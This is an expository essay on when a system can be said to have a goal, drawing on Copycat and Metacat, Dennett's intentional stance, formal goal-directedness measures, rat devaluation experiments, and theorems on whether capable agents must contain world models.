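*Metacat* (Marshall, 1999) reproduces Mitchell's results from 1,000 runs on "abc becomes abd, so what does mrrjjj become?" The most common answer by far was mrrkkk, which is also the most common among people. A subtler answer is mrrjjjj. The letters in mrrjjj come in groups of one, two and three. These lengths form a sequence like abc, so the last length should increase to four.

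A Python version of the program, fargonauts' *Copycat*, was run ten times on "abc becomes abd, so what does ppqqrr become?" It answered ppqqss six times, with an average final temperature of 23.4, and ppqqrs four times, with an average of 37.3. The documentation treats frequency as a sign of how obvious an answer is and a low temperature as a sign of how elegant it is. By these measures, ppqqss was both more obvious and more elegant, but ten runs are too few to say much about either.

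Marshall notes that the most obvious answer isn't necessarily the best, and that runs producing insightful answers typically end at very low temperatures. Copycat stops at its first answer and reports the temperature. If it were trying to reach the lowest temperature it could, it would presumably keep looking after finding an ordinary answer. Hofstadter and Mitchell realised only long after building temperature into the program that the final temperature could indicate an answer's quality.

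According to Marshall, final temperatures often agree quite well with people's judgments of quality. This is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence that Copycat judges analogies as people do, because its designers set the conceptual depths by their own sense of which insights were good. The program also sometimes gives bizarre answers, for example by grouping the last three letters of ppqqrrss as rss for no particular reason, and it has no way to detect them.

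### Hitting the same wall nine times

Marshall reports that on the xyz problem, Copycat tries to take the successor of z an average of nine times per run, and sometimes twenty or thirty times. After a failure, it often breaks its structures and then rebuilds the same ones. People usually change their approach or give up after a few failures.

A simple calculation suggests that the program gains little from its failures. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of failing at z, whatever happened before. The average number of failures before an answer is then p/(1 − p), or 9 if p is 0.9. About 12 per cent of runs would have at least twenty failures (0.9²⁰), and about 4 per cent at least thirty. These figures fit Marshall's description, although the attempts in a real run aren't fully independent, since a failure leaves the letter z active for a while.

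Marshall's Metacat added a record of the program's own behaviour, called the Temporal Trace. It lists the most important events of a run in order, and codelets search it for patterns much as other codelets search the letter strings. Metacat also added the Themespace, which contains themes. These represent the ideas behind the program's current interpretation, such as the idea that the two strings run in the same direction. When codelets find that the program keeps reaching the same dead end, they can put negative pressure on the themes involved. This weakens structures that fit those themes and makes the program more likely to try something else. Marshall named some of these codelets "jootsers", from Hofstadter's phrase "jumping out of the system".

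Metacat also has a memory that lasts from one problem to the next and stores descriptions of answers and dead ends. The program can use these descriptions to compare two answers and explain how they differ, whereas Copycat could report only that one answer had a lower temperature than another.

Marshall demonstrates these abilities in selected runs, including several on the xyz problem. The runs show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it helps. Marshall also reports that Metacat sometimes produced implausible rules and misleading explanations of why an answer made sense.

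### Does self-monitoring bring back a central goal?

The Temporal Trace is in one place and many codelets can use it, but it only records what has happened. A theme under negative pressure is closer to a goal, because it is a readable state that influences building throughout the Workspace, and the program can lift the pressure or apply it to another theme. However, it specifies only an idea to avoid, and many different answers would avoid it. The aim of escaping from repetition is implicit in the jootsers' code, as good performance was in the triggers of Maes's second network, and isn't written in the Trace or the Themespace.

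Metacat does get a central goal when a person supplies an answer and asks the program to justify it. Given the answer mrrjjjj, for example, it has to find an interpretation of the strings that produces that answer. The supplied answer specifies the result, codelets can compare their rules with it, and the person can replace it with mrrkkk without changing any code. This is close to what Minsky meant by a difference-engine. The codelets are still small and the lottery still picks them at random, so a program can have a central goal without a component that plans how to reach it.

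In this case the answer came from outside, not from the self-monitoring. Monitoring matters because it lets the program respond to its own lack of progress. An explicit goal alone would not guarantee that, as the thermostat with the broken boiler shows.

### Codelets in an agent that has to act

Copycat and Metacat answer a question and stop. LIDA, an architecture from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, uses codelets in an agent that has to keep acting. It grew out of IDA, a program the group built to help the US Navy assign sailors to new posts.

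LIDA runs in short cycles, several per second. Codelets build an interpretation of the current situation, and attention codelets pick out parts of it that might matter. These parts compete, and the program broadcasts the winner to all its other components, an idea from the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness. The broadcast activates possible actions, each stored with the conditions in which it applies and its expected result. A separate stage, which the group adapted from Maes's network, then picks one of these actions.

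The agent's motivation comes from built-in feelings, which mark events as good or bad for it. In a simulated animal, these might include hunger and pain. Feelings affect both what wins the competition for attention and which action the agent chooses. To make the animal seek something new, an engineer could add a feeling and connect it to the relevant events without changing most of the codelets.

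## When does behaviour justify saying that a system has a goal?

Someone who watched LIDA's simulated animal eat whenever it was hungry would say that it wanted food, without knowing anything about codelets. From *Intentional Systems* (1971) onwards, Dennett argued that such descriptions are justified when they predict behaviour well. On this view, an observer can say that a system has a goal without first finding that goal inside it.

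In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses physical laws and the thing's physical make-up. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, so people can predict, without opening the clock, when an alarm will ring. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. In chess, this rarely identifies an opponent's next move, but it can narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

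Dennett rules out cases where attributing beliefs and desires to a system doesn't help predict its behaviour. A lectern, for example, behaves just like an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. Attributing a goal to the robot Allen does help. An observer who knows that Allen is heading for the far end of a room can predict roughly where it will end up, even if people walk in front of it. Predicting this from twelve sonar readings and the rules of fourteen modules would be much harder.

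A sufficiently good physicist could predict a system's behaviour without attributing goals to it. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker phones in an order for 500 shares. They would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, an engineer could predict each turn of the robot Allen's wheels without noticing that many different detours lead to the same place. Dennett writes that "the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", but that whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact.

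### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, imagine a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which every row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If a few dots are wrong, "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is still much shorter than the full list, so the pattern is real by this criterion.

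This criterion doesn't require an orderly process behind the pattern. Dennett points out that order can be the statistical effect of many small events, and that a system can follow a rule it doesn't explicitly represent. Copycat's preference for certain answers is a good example of both.

The criterion also allows several real patterns in the same data. One observer might use a simple pattern and accept many errors, while another uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both could make money betting on what comes next. Dennett thinks two interpretations of one person could be equally reliable overall and still disagree about an important case, with no deeper fact to settle which was right. Allen's corridor finder usually picked the most distant point in the room, so "Allen wants to explore" and "Allen wants to be far from where it is now" might predict its movements about equally well.

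### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a calculation to choose between stances. They treat a system as a device if a table of responses describes it best, and as an agent if a goal does. A thermostat is borderline because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the set point" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go without looking ahead is purely reactive, but the intentional stance suits it because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

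Their test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's response depended only on its last move and on what was in front of it. An agent tried to reach one of the balloons and made some proportion of mistakes. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed moves and D is the average for the device descriptions. The table gives the negative natural logarithms of A and D, so a lower number means a better fit.

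| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the straight path, the difference of about 6.9 makes the agent description roughly 940 times as likely. The random path shows a weakness of the method, which only compares the two descriptions. The path comes out as 92 per cent likely to be a device, even though neither description fits it well.

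The results also depend on which descriptions the experimenters allow. In the fourth case, they let the agent change goals. If they hadn't, the agent description's figure would rise to 92.1 and the device description would score better. A triangle that followed walls was also classed as a device, which suggests that Matarić's wall-following robot would be too. But the only goals the experimenters allowed were the four balloons, and the result might have been different if they had included "stay close to a wall".

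The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter rule in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. This excludes the thermostat, which always does the same thing for the same reason. Allen probably meets the rule when it is travelling to a chosen place, because turning left round a chair, turning right round a person and squeezing through a gap have little in common except where they lead.

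### A goal for everything

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system behaves as if it had goals, unless something limits which goals and beliefs an observer may attribute to it. In their framework, the observer imagines an environment that the system believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of success in that imagined environment.

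Every system has at least one permissible attribution. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, then any behaviour is optimal. A stricter requirement is that the system's behaviour be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that can meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond in the same way to the same history. Whether such a system is a falling stone or a chess champion, the observer can attribute to it the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of success.

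McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour, and say that Orseau and colleagues' approach has to address it. That approach can avoid the problem because it considers only a few goals or gives less weight to complicated ones. McGregor and colleagues accept that some attributions are more useful than others, but their framework can't yet rank them. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) look beyond matching behaviour and check whether a system's internal states change as an agent's beliefs should, which requires a model of how the system works.

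### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, limit the possible goals by choosing in advance which outcomes a goal may concern. They then measure how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

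MEG(π, U) = max over m in M(U) of E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

- π is the system's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each action in each situation.
- U is the utility function, which gives a higher number to outcomes that serve the supposed goal better.
- D is one of the system's decisions, |D| is the number of actions available at that decision, and Σ_D adds up the results for all decisions.
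- Pa_D is the information on which the decision depends.
- M(U) is a set of model policies. For every level of average utility that is possible, it contains the most random policy that achieves that level.
- m is one of these model policies, and m(D | Pa_D) is the probability it gives to the action that the system takes.
- E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows its own policy.

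Using the most random policies means that the observer assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. For a single decision, a model policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × the average utility of the action).

If β is zero, the choice is random. As β rises, the model picks the best action more often, and if β is negative, it picks the worst one most often. Taking the maximum in the formula means finding the β that best fits the system.

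Suppose that a mouse can go left or right, and that there is cheese on one side or the other with equal odds. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The mouse can smell the cheese and goes to the correct side 90 per cent of the time, wherever the cheese is. The best model does the same (β is about 1.1), while a random guess gives each side a probability of 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

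0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits.

A mouse that picks the correct side half the time scores 0, and one that always picks it scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. The mouse in MacDermott and colleagues' example is right 80 per cent of the time and scores 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural logarithms they use). A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese because it finds the cheese only half the time.

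The score is directly connected to Dennett's criterion. Listing 100 of the mouse's choices takes 100 bits. Someone who knows where the cheese was each time, and that the mouse goes towards it 90 per cent of the time, can use a code that needs only about 47 bits on average. This saves 0.53 bits per choice, before subtracting the bits needed to state the goal.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because reliable failure is no more likely to be an accident than reliable success. They note that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

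### Allen and a planner at the same junction

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly puts Allen at a T-junction with a long corridor on one side and a short one on the other, swapping the sides at random. Allen's corridor finder favours distant points, so suppose Allen enters the long corridor in 90 per cent of trials, whichever side it is on. Allen then scores 0.53 bits for the goal of being in the long corridor. With the exploring layer switched off, Allen would wander into each corridor equally often and score 0.

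Allen has no state that specifies being in long corridors, yet it gets the same score, 0.53 bits, as a planner that stores the sentence "the robot is in the long corridor" but misjudges the corridors' lengths in one trial out of ten. The formula contains only the probabilities of actions in given situations, so two systems that act alike must get the same score, however differently they work inside.

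The score depends on which outcomes the experimenter chooses to measure. If the supposed goal could concern Allen's own movements, a version of Allen that never varied its responses would get the maximum score whatever it did, which is the same problem as in the lectern example. If the experimenter measured only the colour of the floor where Allen stopped, the score could be close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence from a particular set of outcomes, so a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal.

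### Cheese that nobody can reach, or miss

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise several objections to this measure, some of which concern goals that an agent can't affect. If there is no cheese in the room, for example, a mouse that wanders at random is as likely to get cheese as one that does anything else. They conclude that the measure would make any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score in such cases is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, then reply that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true but doesn't undermine the measure, since it only means that watching a mouse in a room without cheese provides no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

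They also imagine a stone that craves cheese. Its only option is to stay where it is, so both logarithms in the formula are zero, and so is the score.

The measure handles goals that an agent can't miss as well as goals that it can't reach. In Rajcic and Søgaard's next example, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They think the measure may fail here, depending on what it means to affect an outcome. The mouse's choice does affect its route, so the theorem about goals that an agent can't affect might not apply as stated. But its proof uses only the fact that every policy has the same average utility. When that is so, the set M(U) contains only random choice, and the score is again 0.

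A related but more serious worry is that the measure doesn't separate wanting from being able. A mouse with a broken leg may want the cheese as much as a healthy one but score far lower. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a method by Tom Everitt and others that first estimates what a system can do, then compares its behaviour with the best it could have done.

### Cheese, or something yellow?

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to dismiss. Any goal has more specific and more general versions, and an observer may have no way to choose among them. The mouse, for example, might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The observer may also be unable to tell whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it.

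The measure can sometimes show which of two goals describes an agent better. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew them towards it. When the goal was a single square, the best possible agent scored 37.8 for reaching it, in natural logarithms. When any of three squares would do, the score fell to 16.8, because reaching one of them was easier and so provided less evidence of a goal. A second calculation searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent. With that function, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. On this evidence, reaching the nearest squares was a better description of the agent's goal than reaching any of the three, although the designers had rewarded all of them equally.

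A test can distinguish two goals only if they would lead to different actions somewhere in it. If all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, "get cheese" and "get something yellow" have the same score. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to offer white cheese or yellow soap. Dennett makes a similar point about the thermostat. The same device could control the water level in a tank, so its states are hardly about temperature. If an engineer gives it more ways to detect cold and respond to it, fewer other jobs will suit it, and the description becomes more specific. For Allen's simple sensors, some questions about detail probably have no answer.

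### Two mice

The last of these objections concerns agents that influence each other. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that move at the same moment, each taking account of the other's choice. This creates a loop in the diagram of causes, which the method doesn't allow. The loop disappears if each mouse reacts to the other's previous move, as real mice would have to. A deeper problem remains if one mouse moves away from the cheese. The other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and this may depend on what the first mouse expects the second to think. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially.

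An experimenter can avoid most of this problem by treating the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings and holding its habits fixed. The score then describes the first mouse with that particular partner, and may change when the partner learns. So the current measure overcomes this objection only for partners whose habits don't change. Similarly, if the two people who herded Allen through a doorway always steer it to the door, Allen may get a high score for reaching doors, but it would lose that score as soon as they left.

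### Is the score objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard, who also failed to identify goals from the weights of small neural networks, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes the relation between a system and the model used to study it. They don't reject such measures, but want researchers to state the assumptions behind them and rely more on simulations of agents in realistic settings.

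The score depends on the outcomes, actions and range of situations that the experimenter picks, but two laboratories that agree on the junction, the corridors and the goal should both find that Allen scores 0.53 bits. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* draws much the same distinction in summarising Dennett: there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer.

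Rajcic and Søgaard do establish that a high score doesn't reveal a hidden property called "having the goal". Dennett would agree, and comparing Allen with the planner leads to the same conclusion. MacDermott and colleagues also admit that a system's score can change considerably in new situations. They suggest that deliberately changing a system's circumstances might separate its true goals from others that merely happen to fit its behaviour. Psychologists had long used a similar method with rats.

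### Spoiling the reward

When a rat presses a lever for food, it may want the food and know that pressing produces it, or the lever may simply trigger the movement. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* calls the first a goal-directed action and the second a habit, citing the psychologist Anthony Dickinson among others for the distinction. The two can look identical, and with enough practice a goal-directed action can become a habit.

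The devaluation test distinguishes goal-directed actions from habits. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with nausea. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces food. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should press less straight away. Withholding the food is essential, because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant.

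An experimenter can also break the link between the action and the outcome, for instance by delivering food just as often when the rat doesn't press the lever. A rat that presses to get food then has no reason to press, even though it likes the food just as much. But the rat needs some experience of the new arrangement first, so devaluation rules out new learning about the lever more reliably.

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes an experiment in which rats had two levers that produced different foods. The experimenters let the rats fill up on one food, then gave them both levers for five minutes, during which neither lever produced food. The rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten. An effect this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments (F = 26.33). It didn't differ reliably among the three groups of rats,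 which had received different drug treatments.

Researchers often summarise the result as an index, as in *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*:

(V − D) / (V + D),

where V is the number of presses for the food that is still valuable and D is the number for the devalued one. A rat that presses 30 times for one and 10 times for the other scores 0.5, while a rat that ignores the change scores 0.

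An animal can show evidence of a goal in one behaviour but not in another. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats received amphetamine before training, which speeds up the formation of habits. Those whose food had become nauseating pressed the lever as much as the others did but visited the food tray less, so only their tray visits reflected the food's loss of value. When pressing produced food again, such rats in a control group treated with saline pressed less, while those treated with the drug eticlopride did not. If pressing had produced food from the start of the test, the experimenters might have mistaken this new learning for evidence of a goal. The difference between lever pressing and tray visits also suggests that it is safer to attribute a goal to a particular behaviour than to the whole animal.

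### Devaluation for machines

*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* argues that researchers should evaluate AI agents as they do other behaving systems, by observing them and disturbing their circumstances. In the older designs, it is hard to find something to devalue, because the outcome has to lose its value for the system, not just for its owner. If someone padded all the furniture, collisions would stop mattering to Brooks, but his robot Allen would avoid the furniture as before. Allen has no state that records how bad a collision is or how good exploring is, so an experimenter has nothing to devalue.

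Pathplan's target is an exception. If an engineer replaced the stored angle and distance halfway through a trip, Allen would head for the new place at once, with no retraining. It would do worse if the engineer broke the link between action and outcome. If the motors were rewired so that a command to drive forwards moved the robot backwards, Pathplan would keep sending headings towards the target, and Allen would keep backing away from it. The relation between headings and movement is built into the wiring, and experience would not change it. At the T-junction, then, Allen can match the planner's score and still be unable to respond if long corridors become worthless.

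Every goal in Maes's network has a strength, so an experimenter can devalue a goal by lowering its strength. With the original settings, cutting the strength of the sanding goal to zero made the workshop robot sweep first instead of last. The robot's behaviour changed immediately, without relearning, so it passes the devaluation test, but only if the experimenter looks at the order of its actions and not just at the finished board.

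The result also depends on settings that do not refer to any goal. If φ, the weight of the current situation, is high enough, the robot sweeps first whether or not it has the goal. It then fails a test that it passed at a lower φ with the same modules and goal list. Someone who did not understand the mechanism would probably not know to look for this. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* takes the similar position that goal-directedness is a matter of behaviour, but that checking for it probably requires knowledge of a system's structure.

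The network also fails when an action stops producing its expected result. If the sandpaper has worn smooth, SAND no longer produces a sanded board, but "board sanded" is still on its add list. Because nothing in the network compares that list with what actually happens, the goal keeps sending activation to SAND and the robot keeps rubbing.

Copycat has no input for marking an answer as worthless, so it would go on giving ijl as often as before even if its users no longer wanted that answer. An engineer could make ijl rarer by changing the conceptual depths, but that would be more like operating on the rat than feeding it. Metacat can respond to a change in an answer's value, but only when a person supplies the answer it has to justify.

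Testing a program that makes random choices also takes many runs. Suppose that Copycat gives a certain answer 60 per cent of the time and that an experimenter's change has no effect on that rate. In about one in six sets of ten runs, the answer will appear four times or fewer, and the experimenter could easily mistake this for a successful devaluation.

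## Must goal-directed behaviour come from a goal stored inside?

At a T-junction, the robot Allen can score as highly as a planner that stores a sentence about the long corridor, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't always come from a goal stored in the agent. But Brooks arranged Allen's modules as he did because he wanted a robot that explored, so perhaps the behaviour still came from a goal stored in his head.

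In 2019, the researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed a general version of this idea: if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program itself, in the history that produced it, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. *Agent structure problem* describes this as a "pre-formal conjecture". Garrabrant left the key terms open but suggested one definition of the architecture: a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal, all of which a planner has.

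### A table that contains every answer

The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table, which lists a response to every possible sequence of observations. If a robot can tell ten situations apart and acts for twenty steps, its table needs 10²⁰ entries for the last step alone. With the right entries, the robot would act perfectly without modelling or searching for anything.

Garrabrant doesn't accept this as a direct counterexample, because something has to fill in the table. Finding the right entries may require a system that models the world and searches for good actions, and that system would be part of the table's history. A short program could avoid the search by printing every possible table, most of them useless. But then someone would have to pick the good one, which is why the conjecture also covers the process that brought the program to our attention.

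Hand-built robots fit the conjecture easily. Brooks had a purpose for Allen, expected rooms and sonar to behave in certain ways, and looked for an arrangement of modules that would work. The chess program that brought its queen out early fits less well. In one of Cummins's versions, the designer had arranged the program's steps to keep the queen at home, so the agent in the program's history wanted the opposite of what the program did. Even if the conjecture is true, then, the goal in a system's history may not be the one its behaviour suggests.

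Ant colonies have no designer, so the conjecture holds for them only if evolution counts as agent-like. Garrabrant was inclined to count it, but doing so risks making the conjecture trivial. If any useful information counts as a model and any process of elimination counts as a search, the conjecture amounts to little more than the claim that reliable success must have some cause.

Others have looked for a version they could prove. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes the theorem they hoped for, which would show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Nobody had proved it at the time. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* adds that researchers did not even have a conjecture in the strict sense, a mathematical statement that is definitely true or false,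 though they did have several older theorems that seemed to support the same conclusion.

### A regulator with no target

The best known of these comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator responds to the state of some system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The proof assumes that each state occurs with a fixed frequency and that the regulator's response can depend directly on the state. A regulator is successful if the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, is as low as possible:

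H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z.

The main step is to show that an optimal regulator's possible responses to any given state all lead to the same outcome. Suppose that in some state its responses sometimes led to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting probability towards whichever was already more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but the simplest one uses a single response for each state. Its response is therefore a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this function.

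For example, suppose a room starts at 10 or 20 degrees with equal odds, and a regulator can warm or cool it by 10 degrees or leave it alone. A regulator that warms the room only when it is cold always ends at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the final temperature is zero. If it fails to warm the cold room one time in ten, the room ends at 10 degrees in 5 per cent of cases, and the entropy rises to 0.29 bits.

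Conant and Ashby's theorem counts a regulator as good if the entropy of its outcomes is as low as possible. A regulator that cools the room whenever it is warm always ends at 10 degrees, so its entropy is zero and it counts as just as good as one that always reaches the intended temperature. Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes, but replace it with entropy before they prove anything. They notice that different patterns of outcomes can share the lowest entropy, and set this aside as a complication. The theorem therefore cannot show that a good regulator stores its goal, because its definition of success doesn't include a goal.

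The theorem also requires little of a model. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a regulator could copy the state to its output and still qualify as a model. A regulator that always does the same thing can qualify too, if that works in every state. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* also calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper possibly the most misleading on any mathematics paper. Conant and Ashby accepted that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they called these unnecessarily complex.

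*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* also proves a stronger result, in which a regulator gets information in two rounds. For example, a robot might look at the sky in the morning and learn only at noon whether its job is to dry laundry or water the garden. Because memory uses resources, the robot should remember as little as it can while still making the best choice at noon. If two morning skies imply different chances of rain, and at least one possible job calls for different actions under them, it has to remember which it saw. If they imply the same chances, it doesn't need to. With enough possible jobs, the robot's memory must therefore match the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign after seeing the sky. That memory is a real model of the weather, which the robot needs because it sees the sky before it has its goal.

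In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) define regulation in terms of a target. The target is a "good set" of combined states of agent and environment, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. An agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then treat each of the agent's internal states as a belief about which environment states are possible, and these beliefs change consistently as new readings arrive. The beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for simple robots that seem to have no model. They also say that the observer imposes the good set, perhaps as the robot's designer, and that it isn't a physical property of the system.

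### Holding the error at zero

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. It is usually stated as a requirement that a feedback regulator contain "a dynamic model of its environment". According to *The Internal Model Principle*, every word of that statement needs qualification. Wonham (2018) asked more precisely whether an internal model is necessary for perfect tracking, meaning that the controlled quantity follows its target with no error.

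A heating system shows why goal-directed behaviour might have to come from a goal stored inside. Suppose that a house loses 1 kilowatt of heat, and that the controller supplies 2 kilowatts for each degree by which the house is too cold. The house settles half a degree below the target, because at the target the controller would supply no heat. To hold the house at the target, the controller has to keep supplying 1 kilowatt when its input, the temperature error, is zero. An integrator can do this because it adds up the error over time and, when the error reaches zero, holds the heating at the level it has reached.

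While the error is zero, the sensor gives the controller no new information, so the controller must itself generate the signal that cancels the disturbance. Cancelling a constant heat loss requires a component that can hold a constant value, and cancelling a loss that rises and falls every 24 hours requires an internal oscillator with the same period. *Distilling the internal model principle part II* sets out a general version of this result, which doesn't depend on the system being linear. It has three conditions. Roughly, feedback means that the controller runs on its own when there is no error, regulation means that there is in fact no error, and observability means that the controller's states over time are enough to distinguish the states of the whole system.

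The theory treats a moving target like a disturbance, so a controller may need to reproduce the target's movements too. This is the closest the principle comes to a stored goal, but it isn't very close. Suppose a house loses 0.1 kilowatts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. The integrator will hold 1 kilowatt whether the target is 20 degrees and the outside air is 10, or the target is 22 and the outside air is 12. An engineer who read the integrator could not tell which temperature the owner wanted. The target enters where the system subtracts the thermometer reading from the set point, a comparison that the principle assumes.

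An ordinary thermostat switches on and off and never holds the error at exactly zero. Allen stopped short of its target whenever the remaining distance was small enough. Neither meets the condition of perfect regulation, so the principle doesn't require either to have a model.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove the much stronger result that agents that can pursue many goals contain a world model. They present it as an answer to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour needs no learned model because the world is its own best model.

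The agent's world has a finite number of states. The agent can see the current state completely, can eventually get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent chooses each action based on the goal it is given and everything that has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

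The proof uses bets to extract the agent's knowledge. Suppose that a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. Before pushing it ten times, the agent must turn left to bet that the door will open at most r times, or right to bet that it will open more often. If r is 6, the left bet wins only 35 per cent of the time, so a perfect agent turns right. If r is 7, the left bet wins 62 per cent of the time, so the agent turns left. Someone who sees this switch can work out, without testing the door, that its chance of opening on each push is between about 65 and 74 per cent.

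More pushes narrow the range. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate from an imperfect agent is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.07. The same method works for every transition, so the agent's choices determine an approximate model of its whole world. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

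The paper also proves that an agent that cares only about the result of its next action need not have such a model. It notes that even if an agent's choices contain the information in such a model, this doesn't prove that the agent uses it to plan.

The goal is one of the theorem's premises. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which uses a goal and a world model to work out how to act, and inverse reinforcement learning, which uses behaviour and a world model to work out the goal. Their method uses behaviour and a goal to work out the world model. Someone has to supply the goal each time, so the method can't also discover it.

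The theorem does not apply to Allen, because nobody could give it the bet about the door. Its exploring layer does accept a target, but only one at a time, which is a goal of depth 1, and at that depth the theorem guarantees nothing about the model. Brooks's robots are therefore consistent with the theorem, which is not a criticism of them. It does give reason to doubt that they could be extended to a wide range of long tasks without acquiring a model.

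### What the 2026 results add

Newer theorems remove some of these restrictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half. A sufficiently general agent would therefore still have a model even if it chose its actions partly at random, as designs like Copycat's do.

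Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average. If one side of a bet wins 75 per cent of the time and the other 25, an agent that achieves 95 per cent of the best possible success rate can choose the wrong side at most 7.5 per cent of the time. Its choices must therefore reflect which side is better. Nayebi also shows that different kinds of task require different kinds of structure. For instance, tasks that fall into separate blocks favour separate modules, and tasks that mix several regimes favour a lasting internal state that tracks the current regime, which Nayebi likens to a simple form of emotion. Such a state might resemble Attila's level of "panic", but it would register what sort of situation the agent is in, not what the agent is trying to achieve. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions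 its tasks never test.

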